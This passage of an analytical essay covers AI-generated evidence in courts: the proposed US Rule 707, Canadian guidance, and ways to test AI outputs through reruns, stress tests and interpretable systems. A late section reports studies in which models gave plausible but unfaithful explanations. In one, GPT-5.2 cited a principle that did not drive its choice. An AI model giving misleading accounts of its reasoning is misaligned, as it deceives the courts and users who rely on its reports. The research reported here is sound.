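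Money helps but does not solve the problem. When The New York Times and other newspapers sued OpenAI over the use of their articles, OpenAI let their lawyers search its training data on two virtual machines. The Times said it spent more than 150 hours searching. Then the newspapers lost the programs and search results stored on one of the machines. They blamed OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI blamed the way the newspapers had used the machine. Either way, the newspapers were doing their research on equipment that their opponent had built and understood better.

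Cen and colleagues list seven things that the stronger party tends to have: the model, its data, its documentation, its usage logs, expertise, computing power and software for running tests. Lawyers usually argue about the first four. But winning a copy of a program does little for a defendant if nobody on the defence side can run it.

One kind of access on the list can often replace another, which may resolve some disputes. A company that is worried about disclosing its source code might instead provide its internal test results and let an expert run the program under supervision. Cen and colleagues propose a three-step test for judges deciding requests for access.

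The judge first compares the evidence each side has. The request fails if the person making it could already prove the claim, or could not prove it even with all the other side's evidence.

The judge then compares the requested access with a baseline, which is the least access needed to reproduce the facts behind the claim:

benefit of requested access ÷ risk of requested access ≥ benefit of baseline access ÷ risk of baseline access

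The benefit is roughly what it would cost the person to get equivalent access independently. The risk is what the company might lose, adjusted for how likely the loss is.

The company may offer an alternative that is just as useful and no worse on this ratio. It may also refuse access and let the judge or jury infer that the hidden evidence would have hurt its case.

Suppose a rejected job applicant sues an employer that ranks candidates with AI. The figures are invented.

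| Access | Benefit | Risk | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: submit test applications | $50,000 | $5,000 | 10 | Baseline |
| Records of past rankings | $120,000 | $10,000 | 12 | Allowed |
| Full source code | $400,000 | $100,000 | 4 | Refused |

The test would at least stop companies from relying on a trade secret claim alone, because the judge would have to estimate the size of the risk. But it can give odd results. If submitting test applications carried a risk of only $1,000, the baseline ratio would rise to 50 and the judge would refuse the ranking records, although nothing about them had changed. The company would also supply most of the figures for its own risk, so it would regain some control over the proof.

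The test needs adapting for criminal trials because the accused does not have to prove a claim. A sensible baseline there would be whatever the defence needs to reproduce the result used against the accused.

### Who gains more from AI?

The best argument that AI helps weaker parties is that they now receive more material than they can read. Rook's lawyer would have needed more than a hundred working years to spend one minute on each of the 14 million files. If an AI tool had picked out 14,000 files that seemed useful to the defence, he could have read them at the same pace in about six weeks. If the collection contained 100 helpful documents and the tool found 80, he would have had 80 documents that he would probably have missed by reading the same number of files at random.

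Prosecutors can use the same tool, but it usually helps most the side with the least capacity to read the files. In a case like Rook's, it would probably change less for the prosecution, because the police had already analysed the files and chosen about 1,100. With AI, they might have found more evidence against him, while the defence, which was unable to review the collection, would have been able to search it properly.

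AI could also help a defence lawyer make the specific request that *Einarsson* requires. A program that reads the whole investigation file might flag an email that mentions a missing attachment, or a week with no messages from someone who normally wrote every day. Either would give a judge a concrete reason to order a further search.

Using AI to review body-camera footage saves defence lawyers time only if they can rely on the result. A lawyer with seven minutes for a client may have no time to check a summary against the recording, and would then be trusting the summary on the client's behalf.

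People without lawyers may have the most to gain from AI, since their alternative is often no help. But courts are starting to restrict which AI tools may process the other side's confidential documents, as in *Morgan v. V2X*. A large law firm can easily buy a tool that meets such conditions, while someone who relies on a free chatbot may have to read the most important documents without AI.

A party who never turns up is the weakest of all, and AI may help them most when the court uses it. In the experiment on Los Angeles debt cases, AI helped law students catch more of the errors in the amounts requested. Debtors would benefit from such checks without using AI themselves or knowing about the checks.

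These gains all come from reading documents that have already been disclosed. When the evidence is a machine's result, being able to read documents better does not help much, and the party that holds the system gains more. This is the more serious imbalance in criminal cases, because police and prosecutors choose the tool and often see its results first. Tybear Miles's lawyer could have used a chatbot to draft a request for the facial recognition records in minutes, but would still have needed the records to find out how low Miles had ranked.

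## Would a new rule of evidence solve the problem?

Since 2023 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a group of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the US Federal Rules of Evidence, has been studying whether AI evidence needs its own rule. Its main proposal, Rule 707, would require a party that offers an AI result without an expert to prove that the result is reliable. The rule would close a real gap, but it would have helped few of the defendants described so far, and it is unlikely to take effect before 2029.

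### The gap in Rule 702

Judges use Rule 702 to check the reliability of expert testimony. If a DNA analyst bases an opinion on a program's output, the check covers the program too. But a party can sometimes put a program's output before a jury without calling an expert. Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee, describes two ways in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). A party can offer the output directly, with a written certificate under Rule 902(13) that the record is genuine. Or it can call an ordinary witness, such as someone who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition search but does not know how the system works.

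Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, writes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026).

Other rules give only partial protection. Rule 701 bars ordinary witnesses from giving opinions that depend on specialised knowledge, but a witness who repeats a program's answer can claim to be giving no opinion. The committee thinks the rule against hearsay probably does not apply, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program.

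Authentication is a low bar. Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can authenticate a result by showing that the process behind it "produces an accurate result", and the judge needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it does. The essay *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, which studies federal rulings from January 2020 to April 2026, discusses the complaint that this wording confuses authenticity with reliability. The committee's staff had warned that repealing the rule might make simpler machine evidence harder to authenticate.

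### The 2025 text and its critics

The committee wrote a separate two-sentence rule rather than change Rule 702, which had just been amended in 2023 and applies to experts of every kind. Under the first sentence, if a party offered "machine-generated evidence" without an expert, and the same conclusion would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave it, the judge could admit it only if it met Rule 702's requirements. The second sentence exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments".

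The Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, published the draft in August 2025 and asked for comments by 16 February 2026. The committee held hearings on 15 and 29 January. According to Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers’ Scrutiny* (2026), lawyers at the first hearing were sceptical of the draft.

The committee had received 59 written comments by the deadline and more than 70 by its meeting in May. Three of the 59 supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

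The most common complaint was that "machine-generated" covered too much. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, pointed out that the phrase, taken literally, includes any computer printout, so a party might have to prove the reliability of an email. The exception for simple instruments didn't solve this, because nobody could say which instruments counted as simple.

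Some critics wanted a separate rule for machines. In the testimony packet for the first hearing of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), one commenter objected that judges would have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that fit models and algorithms. The committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, answered that a special test would create two standards for the same output, one when an expert presented it and another when no expert did. His answer is persuasive, because a party could otherwise choose whichever standard was easier to meet.

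### The May 2026 redraft, clause by clause

The committee rewrote the rule in May 2026. To see how the new version would work, suppose federal prosecutors want to show a jury that a program matched a robbery defendant's face to a still from a shop camera. Their only witness is the officer who ran the search.

Clause (a), on reliability, requires the prosecutors to show that the match meets Rule 702's requirements, which the redraft includes in full. The hardest part here is showing that the program's methods were reliably applied to this case, because a program that works well on passport photographs may work badly on a grainy still.

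Under clause (b), the prosecutors must "ordinarily" provide an expert who can explain how the system reliably produced the match. The officer could not explain this. In exceptional circumstances, the judge may accept other proof that the match is reliable. In a note to the rule, the committee gives the example of convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate.

An opponent would need to ask which error rate the studies measured. Suppose the program wrongly matches photographs of two different people once in every 10,000 comparisons. That is a good result for checking one traveller against one passport. But a search of a million mugshots at the same rate would return about 100 false matches, so the study would be little help in judging whether the match in evidence is right.

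**Clause (c)** requires the prosecutors to notify the defence that they intend to offer the match, early enough to give it a fair chance to respond. In 2025 the committee had discussed notice only in its commentary, partly because the Justice Department had concerns about it.

Under **clause (d)**, the rule does not apply to facts beyond dispute, which a judge may accept without proof. Courts already treat distances from Google Maps this way, so nobody would need an expert to prove that two towns are 40 miles apart, but the face match would not qualify.

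Clause (e) defines "artificial intelligence" as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set. The committee took this definition from a 2020 statute.

The definition has one clear advantage for a challenger. It does not require a system to learn, so the maker of COMPAS could not avoid it with its usual argument that the product is not AI. It is less clear whether the definition covers a program that only calculates. PopStats and New York's FST, two of the DNA programs with the best-documented mistakes, followed rules written by people, and a prosecutor could argue that they made no "predictions". The 2025 wording would have covered both, so in fixing the problem of the email, the committee may have excluded some faulty software. The loss is small as long as laboratories send an expert to explain DNA results, because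 Rule 702 then applies.

In its note, the committee also tells judges to consider whether the training data represent the relevant population, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it, and what records the system keeps or deletes. Judges should also ask whether the opponent has had as much information about the process as a human expert would have to disclose. If this version became law, a lawyer in Rankin's position could cite that last point when a vendor refused to share anything.

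If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result. But a party can overcome this presumption if an expert describes how developers trained the system and shows, for example through validation studies, that it rarely errs. Few people can explain an individual answer from a large neural network, so most of the difficult cases would probably depend on this exception.

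### Who wants the rule

The Justice Department would prefer to have no Rule 707. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, told the committee in May that the problem had not yet arisen in court. She thought judges could already demand an expert under Rule 611, which gives them control over how parties present evidence. She also expected disputes over technologies that combine AI with ordinary software, and thought "judicial notice" was too subjective to reliably exempt accepted tools.

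Nicole Owens, the federal public defender for Idaho, said that defenders were already seeing AI evidence offered without experts. She gave the example of Cellebrite, a product that police use to copy the contents of phones. A plain copy may not need an expert. But if someone feeds the copy into an AI tool that finds patterns or infers who is connected to whom, the tool is doing an analyst's work, and she wanted its conclusions to meet the same standard as an analyst's.

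According to Furman, the ACLU and the New York City Bar Association agreed that the problem exists today, especially in criminal cases. Law professor Andrea Roth told the committee that a judge could now admit Cellebrite's analytical conclusions through an ordinary witness with no Rule 702 check, which she called untenable. She also asked for a good-cause exception to the notice clause, because defendants may discover only during the trial that they need an expert.

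The minutes of the May meeting record examples but no figures from either side on how common such evidence is, so it is hard to say whether the Justice Department or the defenders are right about that. The Justice Department's case for waiting is also weaker than it looks, because a rule would make little difference to prosecutors if such evidence is rare, and the defenders are right that judges need one if it is common. The stronger argument for delay is that a badly drafted definition could burden evidence that nobody seriously disputes.

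Defence lawyers can use Shapiro's point about Rule 611 in the meantime. If the prosecution presents a facial recognition match through an officer's testimony, they can ask the judge to require an expert, and can mention that the Justice Department has told the rule-makers that judges have this power.

### Would it invite AI evidence without experts?

The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that the 2025 text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Other critics feared that under it, AI evidence could be admitted without an expert.

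The worry is reasonable. A lawyer who offers AI output without an expert today risks having the judge treat it as expert testimony and exclude it. Under the 2025 text, an expert would have been clearly optional, and the lawyer would have known exactly what to prove instead. Experts are expensive, as 3M's $90,000 engineer shows, so some lawyers would have tried to do without one.

Whether the jury would then hear more untested evidence depends on how many more parties would try to offer AI results without an expert and how strictly judges would apply the test. Suppose parties now offer 20 such results a year and judges admit 15. These figures and those in the table are invented.

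| | Results offered without an expert | Share admitted | Reach the jury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20 | 75% | 15 |
| Rule 707, strict judges | 40 | 25% | 10 |
| Rule 707, lenient judges | 40 | 50% | 20 |

The committee has some reason to expect judges to be lenient, since it amended Rule 702 in 2023 because of their leniency towards experts. But even lenient judges would do at least some checking of each result, which the present rules don't guarantee.

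The redraft removes most of the temptation. If a party ordinarily has to provide an expert to get the evidence admitted, it saves little by leaving the expert out of the trial. In May the committee compared three versions of the requirement:

| Version | Expert needed to show the judge that the result is reliable | Expert needed at trial |
|---|---|---|
| One | Always | No |
| Two | Ordinarily | No |
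| Three | Always | Yes |

Members preferred Version Two, the text set out above. Its weakness is that the jury might never hear from the expert. Roth assumed that "providing" an expert would not always mean live testimony, since lawyers can already offer an expert's conclusions by affidavit (a sworn written statement) at a *Daubert* hearing. The judge might therefore rule based on a document, and the officer would then tell the jury about the match.

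Lawyers for Civil Justice, a coalition of corporations and defence lawyers, raised the same problem in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. It asked the committee to consider whether AI evidence can be meaningfully tested at trial if the opponent has no expert to cross-examine. Companies facing lawsuits and people facing prosecution seldom want the same evidence rules, but here their interests coincide.

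In its note, the committee accepts that losing cross-examination is a concern and suggests substitutes. The opponent could introduce reports, data or its own expert, or show that the system has given inconsistent results. The judge should also consider telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it. But an accused person without money has no expert to call, and a standard instruction has the same weakness as Wisconsin's COMPAS cautions.

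Version Three would solve this by requiring the expert to appear, but it would make Rule 707 nearly identical to Rule 702 and could waste an expert's time when nobody disputes the result. As a compromise, the rule could let the opponent demand the expert after receiving notice. Many states already treat laboratory certificates this way. Prosecutors give notice that they will rely on a certificate, and the accused can insist that the analyst appear. In criminal cases, at least, the committee could add this option to clause (c) in one sentence.

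Bellin turns instead to the rule against hearsay. If AI output counted as hearsay, courts would exclude it when a party offered it through an ordinary witness, unless it fit an exception. An officer, for example, could not simply repeat ChatGPT's conclusion. This change would go against appeal courts that have held that machines do not make statements. It might also help defendants invoke the Confrontation Clause, which applies only to hearsay, although judges could still read the Clause differently from the evidence rule.

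### What Rule 707 would not reach

Rule 707 covers only evidence that a party offers at trial without an expert, and only conclusions that would count as expert testimony if a person gave them. That leaves out most of the ways AI has caused trouble for defendants.

| Use of AI | Would Rule 707 apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An officer tells the jury that a program matched the defendant's face | Yes | No expert vouches for the match |
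| An officer presents an AI tool's list of a suspect's key contacts | Probably | The tool has done an analyst's work |
| A developer explains a DNA program's likelihood ratio | No | Rule 702 already applies |
| Police find a suspect by facial recognition, and prosecutors call only an eyewitness | No | Nobody offers the search as evidence |
| An officer testifies from a report that AI drafted | Probably not | An account of events is not expert opinion |
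| A judge sees a risk score at sentencing | No | The Federal Rules of Evidence do not apply there |
| A judge asks a chatbot about a disputed fact | No | No party has offered the answer |

The rule would also bind only federal courts, and the Cybercheck prosecutions took place in state courts. Even an Ohio version of Rule 707 would not have applied in Adarus Black's trial if the judge treated the program's creator, who testified, as an expert.

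States often copy the federal rules, so a federal Rule 707 could spread to state courts. According to Bellin, the states have not yet reached a consensus of their own.

No evidence rule could control what police do before a trial or what a judge asks in private, so the table is not an argument against Rule 707. But adopting the rule would leave most of the problem unsolved. For example, clause (c) would give a defendant notice of a search that prosecutors plan to show the jury, which they would have to reveal anyway. But Miles needed to know about a search that prosecutors did not plan to mention.

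### Delay

The redraft would have needed a new round of public comment, but the committee agreed unanimously in May to hear from AI specialists and practising lawyers first. Members wanted help defining AI and deciding how a party could show that an AI conclusion is reliable. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that the rule, in any form, was then more than three years from taking effect.

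The committee met in Boston on 15 October. In *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026), the commentator Markus Brinsa describes the meeting's opening panel, on deepfakes, which included a policy lawyer from OpenAI, a product manager from Meta, academic researchers and a representative of the federal defender system. Deepfakes are fabricated recordings, a different problem from a genuine program that may give a wrong answer.

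A separate draft, Rule 901(c), would require a party who claims that an item was fabricated with AI to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side would then have to persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. The committee has kept the draft in reserve, partly because only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had faced such a challenge.

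Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI project. It cites worries about the burden on litigators, the difference in pace between technology and rule-making, and the difficulty of defining AI. Bellin goes further and says the federal proposal did not survive the comment period. That is true of the 2025 text, but the committee replaced it with a better draft.

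In November 2024, Furman called AI output offered without an expert "a real problem" that would become a bigger one, according to Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules*. The problem remains, but the mood has changed since the committee tried to write the rule and found how hard it is to describe the software it should cover. The specialists may help, but any definition will face the same difficulty a few years later. A rule that depends on the kind of conclusion, as the phrase "would be subject to Rule 702" already does, should stay useful longer than one that depends on the kind of software. The committee could keep that phrase and list ordinary records, such as emails and plain copies of phones, as exceptions.

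### Canada

Canada is trying both guidance and formal rules. The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees federally appointed judges, has published guidance on digital evidence that may involve AI. The guidance tells judges how to apply existing principles, including authentication, reliability, the chain of custody and the right to cross-examine. It is not binding and creates no new law, as the defence lawyer Lee (2026) explains in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*.

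The guidance addresses the risk that a court will accept a fabricated recording as genuine, and the opposite risk that someone will dismiss a genuine recording as fake. A judge should neither accept a claim of fakery merely because deepfakes exist nor dismiss it without considering it. One of the council's examples is *R. v. Medow* (2025), in which an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes are improving but rejected unsupported claims that police had manipulated body-camera footage.

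Such guidance avoids the long process that has held up Rule 707, and the council can revise it as the technology changes. But it gives defendants no new rights, and judges are free to ignore it. Cross-examination and the chain of custody work well for finding out whether somebody altered a video, but they are much less useful for testing a facial recognition match, where the custody records may be perfect and the only witness may know nothing about the program.

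Ontario's proposals may come closer to addressing the American problem. Wilbur (2026) reported on 3 November, in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, that the province's Civil Rules Committee had draft rules on both AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, and that the text was due that month. As rules of civil procedure, they might help an Ontario business that disputes an AI damages estimate, but a person accused of a crime there would still depend on the existing law of evidence.

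## What does a party need in order to test an AI output?

Rule 707 would make a party prove that its AI result is reliable, but an opponent would still need the means to dispute that proof. What the opponent needs depends on how AI entered the case. For example, a saved prompt helps a good deal in testing a chatbot's answer but is no use in testing a DNA program. Most methods of testing are fairly cheap if someone plans for them before the dispute, but some are impossible afterwards.

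### Keeping records and running the query again

The simplest test is to put the same question to the same system and compare the answers. An opponent can do this only if the user kept the exact prompt, the documents submitted with it, the output, the date, the settings and the model version. Testing tools that search files or call other programs requires more records. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) lists logs of what the tool retrieved, snapshots of the text the model was working from, and traces of its calls to other software. Without these records, nobody can reliably work out weeks later why a result occurred.

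To test an AI output, a party needs to know which version of the model produced it. A dated name such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" refers to one fixed version, but a general name such as "gpt-4o" is an alias that can point to different versions over time, as *LLM Code Smells* (2026) explains. The model's behaviour may therefore change even if the customer's own software does not. An expert who writes "I used ChatGPT" has not identified the version that produced the answer.

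Rerunning the query can show that an answer is unstable. Suppose a detective's AI tool labels a text message a threat. The defence runs the same query 20 times and gets "threat" 13 times and "joke" seven times. A jury should know about this split, although it does not show which reading is right. Twenty identical answers would be some evidence that the answer is stable, but not proof, because a model that answers differently one time in seven still has about a 5% chance of giving the same answer 20 times. Rewording the question can also show whether the prompt led the model to its answer.

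AI models often give different answers when asked the same thing more than once. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026), eight models listed the rules and conditions in sets of written instructions, several times each. In 72% of the combinations of model and instructions, the lists were not all the same. Setting a model's randomness to zero does not guarantee identical answers.

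An exact repeat may be impossible if the model runs on a provider's computers. The service Sarkar used withdrew four of the eight models within ten weeks, so nobody can run the study again as he designed it. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested whether four hosted models favoured some company founders over others in September 2025. A year later, the providers had retired two of the models, and a third was no longer available through the same route. The fourth kept its name but gave significantly different results. Providers promised anywhere from no notice to six months' notice of such changes, and they missed the notice period in both cases Facchini could check.

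A provider can also change a model without telling anyone. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked hosted GPT models on one scientific task for 18 months and found that a single undocumented update shifted their accuracy within a day.

Many court cases last longer than AI models stay in service. When the judge in *Matter of Weber* put his own question to Copilot, he was testing whatever version was running that day, which may not have been the one the expert used. If a later run gives a different answer, the opponent cannot tell whether the first answer was a fluke or the provider has changed the model. In Facchini's tests, successor models favoured founders from elite universities, as their predecessors had, but by different amounts. So a rerun on a successor may still reveal a bias that a model family shares, but not how strongly it affected the original answer.

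A party who expects a dispute can therefore run the query many times on the day and keep every answer. It can also run a model on its own computers, where no provider can alter it. Engineers are working on the remaining randomness, and *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) cites two new techniques for making a model's runs repeatable. But Sarkar warns against treating repeatability as accuracy, since a system can give the same wrong answer every time.

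Storing logs costs little, but removing private or privileged material and arguing about who has to produce the rest are expensive. In written testimony on Rule 707 to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules in January 2026, the lawyer Mark Abramowitz pointed out that ChatGPT runs inside many other companies' products, and asked whether OpenAI would have to open its files whenever one of those products supplied evidence. A sensible first step would be to demand logs from whoever used the product, and go to the model's maker only if the logs reveal a problem that can't be explained from them.

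### Testing on cases like this one

To measure how often a system is wrong, a party needs to test it on cases with known answers, because rerunning a query cannot show this. Independent scientists could run such tests if they had copies of the software, but some vendors refuse them research licences. Abebe, Hardt and colleagues (2022) report in *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* that the same vendors tell judges their tools have passed peer review. Andrea Roth notes in *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* that some training courses are open only to law enforcement. She proposes that defence experts and academics should presumptively get a licence for any software the government uses to produce evidence of guilt.

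A licence would let outsiders find errors that a developer missed or did not want to look for. But finding a general fault may not help a particular defendant. Roth describes a New Jersey case in which an expert reviewed the code of the Alcotest breathalyser, documented 19,500 errors and thought nine of them could affect a reading. The court still admitted the reading, partly because he could not say with reasonable certainty that the errors had caused a false result in that case.

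The method Abebe and colleagues propose is meant to narrow this gap between a tool's general record and one person's case. They imagine a DNA program that is always right on 99% of mixtures and always wrong on the other 1%. Its overall accuracy is excellent, and it is useless to a defendant whose sample belongs to the 1%. The defence should therefore look for plausible conditions, close to those of the case, under which the program fails. It does this in three steps:

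1. Gather all the test cases with known answers, usually from existing validation studies and public databases.
2. Pick out several sets of them that resemble the defendant's case in different ways.
3. Choose a measure of error and a limit, and check each set against the limit.

In the formal version, A is the program, Q is one set of test cases, and F is the whole family of sets the defence has chosen. The program passes only if

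check(A, Q) = Pass for every Q in F

so one relevant failure is enough. Abebe and colleagues use the example of a two-person DNA mixture. One set would match it on the amount of DNA, another on the maker of the laboratory's equipment, and a third on the proportions of the two people's DNA.

Suppose the police find about 100 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of DNA on a gun, a mixture from three people. The defence collects results in which the program compared mixtures with people known not to have contributed to them, and sets a limit of 1% on how often the program may wrongly include such a person. These figures are invented.

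| Test cases | Comparisons | Wrongly included | Rate | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4,000 | 20 | 0.5% | Pass |
| Three people | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% | Pass |
| 80–120 picograms | 1,000 | 8 | 0.8% | Pass |
| Three people and 80–120 picograms | 200 | 7 | 3.5% | Fail |

The vendor could truthfully tell the jury that its error rate is 0.5%, but the rate is seven times higher on mixtures like the one from the gun. A party could not have found this by looking at only the number of people or only the amount of DNA.

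Prosecutors could fairly reply that anyone who searches enough small sets will find a bad one. If the true error rate is 0.5% everywhere, a set of 200 comparisons will contain one error on average. But a lawyer who looks at 20 separate sets of that size has about an 80% chance of finding at least one with three or more errors, exceeding the 1% limit. Seven errors would be much harder to explain by chance, because the probability of finding that many in any of the 20 sets is well under 1%. The defence should say how many sets it examined, just as a company should say how many times it ran its own tests.

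A small test set can also make a program look more accurate than it is. If the program makes no mistakes in 50 comparisons, its true error rate could still be as high as 6%. Abebe and colleagues would count this result as a failure, which gives vendors a reason to test their products under the conditions in which police use them. This approach may be too harsh, because any sample becomes unusual if the defence matches it on enough features, leaving few comparisons to test. Abebe and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and leave open what a judge should do when prosecutors object to the defence's choices.

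The method would also work for other tools whose answers someone can check. Abebe and colleagues suggest testing video analysis on night-time footage if the crime happened at night, and note that gunshot detectors may do worse around traffic and fireworks. The method cannot show whether a DNA likelihood ratio is the right size. Roth quotes two statisticians who explain that a laboratory can compare a measured concentration with the true one, but a likelihood ratio has no true value to compare it with, so the defence has to vary the model's assumptions.

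### Glass boxes

The law professor Brandon Garrett and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would rather courts used systems people can read than relied on probing systems from outside. In *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024), they call a system interpretable, or a "glass box", if people can see which factors it used and how it combined them. They think due process requires interpretable systems in criminal trials, and they would extend the requirement to bail and sentencing.

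Garrett and Rudin answer the usual objection, that opaque systems are more accurate, by saying that this depends on the data. For information that fits in a table, such as age and number of arrests, they report that most modern methods, including very simple ones, are about equally accurate. This may be because reoffending depends heavily on chance. When no model can predict very well, many models do about equally well, and at least one is likely to be simple.

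A glass box also makes wrong inputs easier to find. Garrett and Rudin write that officials in Broward County, Florida, apparently used the wrong COMPAS score for years, applying one designed for parole to people awaiting trial. A defendant who could see the factors and weights might have noticed. But a readable formula can still be based on biased arrest records, so the tool still needs to be tested on local people.

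Their argument is strong for risk scores and weaker for faces, voices and recordings, where they accept that neural networks work best. They cite a network that identified birds as accurately as comparable opaque networks and showed which features it relied on, such as a woodpecker's red cap. That is encouraging, but identifying a bird in a clear picture is easier than identifying a face in grainy footage from a shop camera.

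Abraham Meltzer, a judge, argues in *Why Black Box AI Evidence Should Not Be Allowed in Criminal Cases* (2024) that courts should exclude opaque systems from criminal cases altogether. He describes an image classifier that labelled a dragonfly on a woven mat a manhole cover, with 99% confidence. The classifier has about 50 million adjustable numbers and performs about 10 billion operations per picture, so nobody can retrace how it went wrong. Anyone looking at the picture can see that the label is wrong, but a jury can't check a DNA result by looking at it.

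A complete ban would also exclude accurate evidence, including evidence that clears somebody. In Duke Law's *How to Protect Due Process Rights in the Age of AI* (2026), Garrett describes the choice as one between interpretable, well-tested AI and opaque AI of uncertain reliability. That omits opaque systems that independent scientists have tested thoroughly, which may be the best available for photographs and sound. Garrett and Rudin (2023) take a position that is easier to defend, placing a substantial burden on the government to justify opaque AI in criminal cases. Prosecutors could hardly meet that burden for a risk score, but they might for a face match if they showed that no interpretable system performs as well and that theirs works on pictures like the one in the case.

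Some software is opaque only because its owner keeps it secret, as Garrett and Rudin note of New York's DNA program FST. Courts do not need new technology to let parties test programs like that.

### What an AI's explanation can prove

If a system is opaque, a lawyer might ask for an explanation of its answer. Developers have tools that produce explanations after the fact, for example by highlighting the parts of a picture that seem to have mattered. Garrett and Rudin distrust these explanations because different tools often disagree about the same answer. In image recognition, the highlighted parts tend to be similar whether the system was right or wrong. Explanations also fail most often on close calls, which are the cases people take to court.

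A chatbot will also give reasons for its answer if asked, but those reasons are more text from the same model. Researchers distinguish a plausible explanation, which sounds reasonable, from a faithful one, which reflects what produced the answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a practical check, which is to change one fact and see whether the answer changes and whether the new explanation mentions that fact. In its example, a model judges a man who stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and the researchers then add that he did so "secretly".

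A lawyer could use the same check in court. Suppose a judge's AI tool rates a witness's story implausible and gives the lack of a date as the reason. The lawyer adds a date and runs the query again. If the rating stays the same, the missing date was probably not decisive. If the rating changes when the lawyer replaces only the witness's foreign surname, and the explanation never mentions names, then the explanation left out a factor that affected the rating. The lawyer would have to run each version many times, because an unstable model may give different answers to the same input.

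The research of 2026 gives some support for taking these explanations seriously. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar questions about matters such as heart disease and income. Other models tried to predict the answer to the second question of each pair, with and without the explanation for the first. The researchers measured the benefit as

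(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 85%, they remove a quarter of the errors, so the score is 25%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models, even stronger ones.

But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one test, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, so the principle cannot have been the reason for its first choice. In the income questions, however, misleading explanations were more closely linked to education and occupation than to sex, race or age.

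Larger models may explain their own answers more faithfully. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models suggested changes to a text that should reverse their own answers. Each doubling in model size was associated with a 12-percentage-point rise in how often the changes worked. Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among commercial models, so a court should not assume that the newest chatbot gives the most faithful reasons.

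There is no agreed way to certify that an AI's explanation of its output is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model produced that output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls measuring faithfulness an open problem because the result can vary with the task and the model. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that explanations can differ between identical runs and argues that existing tests do not suit them. A model's statements about its own confidence are no more reliable. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that such statements changed with the surrounding wording while the model's actual state stayed the same.

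A party can therefore use a chatbot's account of its reasoning to decide which fact to change in the next run or which document to read. But the account can't prove that the stated reason produced the answer, or that the answer is right. If an expert testifies that "the program explained its reasoning," the court has no basis for relying on that explanation until somebody checks the reasons independently.

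### Roth's principles

Parties need procedures that give them access to all these methods. Roth proposes four principles for machine evidence, mainly because questioning a witness in court reveals little about a program.

- Front-end safeguards: independent scientists should test a system before anyone uses its results in court.
- Access: each side should be able to run the other's program with different inputs, see its assumptions and earlier outputs, and examine its training data.
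- Contestation: defendants should have experts, and a say in how developers design and test the tools.
- Human judgment: no one should lose their liberty through a wholly automated decision.

The right to run a program with different inputs comes closest to replacing cross-examination, because changing the inputs serves the same purpose as asking a witness a hypothetical question. Roth would also let defendants use the state's technology to look for evidence of innocence, even if the police did not use it in their case.

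She points to a useful English rule in the Criminal Justice Act 2003. If a machine-generated statement depends on information that a person supplied, prosecutors cannot use it unless they prove that the information was accurate. In Adarus Black's trial, a similar rule could have required prosecutors to prove, with little effort, that the phone numbers the police gave Cybercheck were his.

Roth also suggests using a second machine to check the first. This helps only if the two make different mistakes. If each program is wrong once in 100 cases and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in the same case about once in 10,000. If half of the first program's errors come from a source the second shares, such as the same training data or the same wrong phone number, both will be wrong about once in 200.

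### Who does the testing?

A court can appoint its own expert, who examines the system and reports to both sides. This suits disputes over secret software, because a vendor has less reason to fear a neutral expert than one an opponent hired. The expert can find coding errors and unsuitable settings at no charge to the accused, but may never ask the question that matters to the defence. Abebe and colleagues think neutral bodies are poorly suited to the kind of stress test they propose, and that public defenders' offices are the natural place for it. A reasonable compromise would have the neutral expert run the tests each side requests and disclose all the results. Roth would also give defendants any data the court's expert had.

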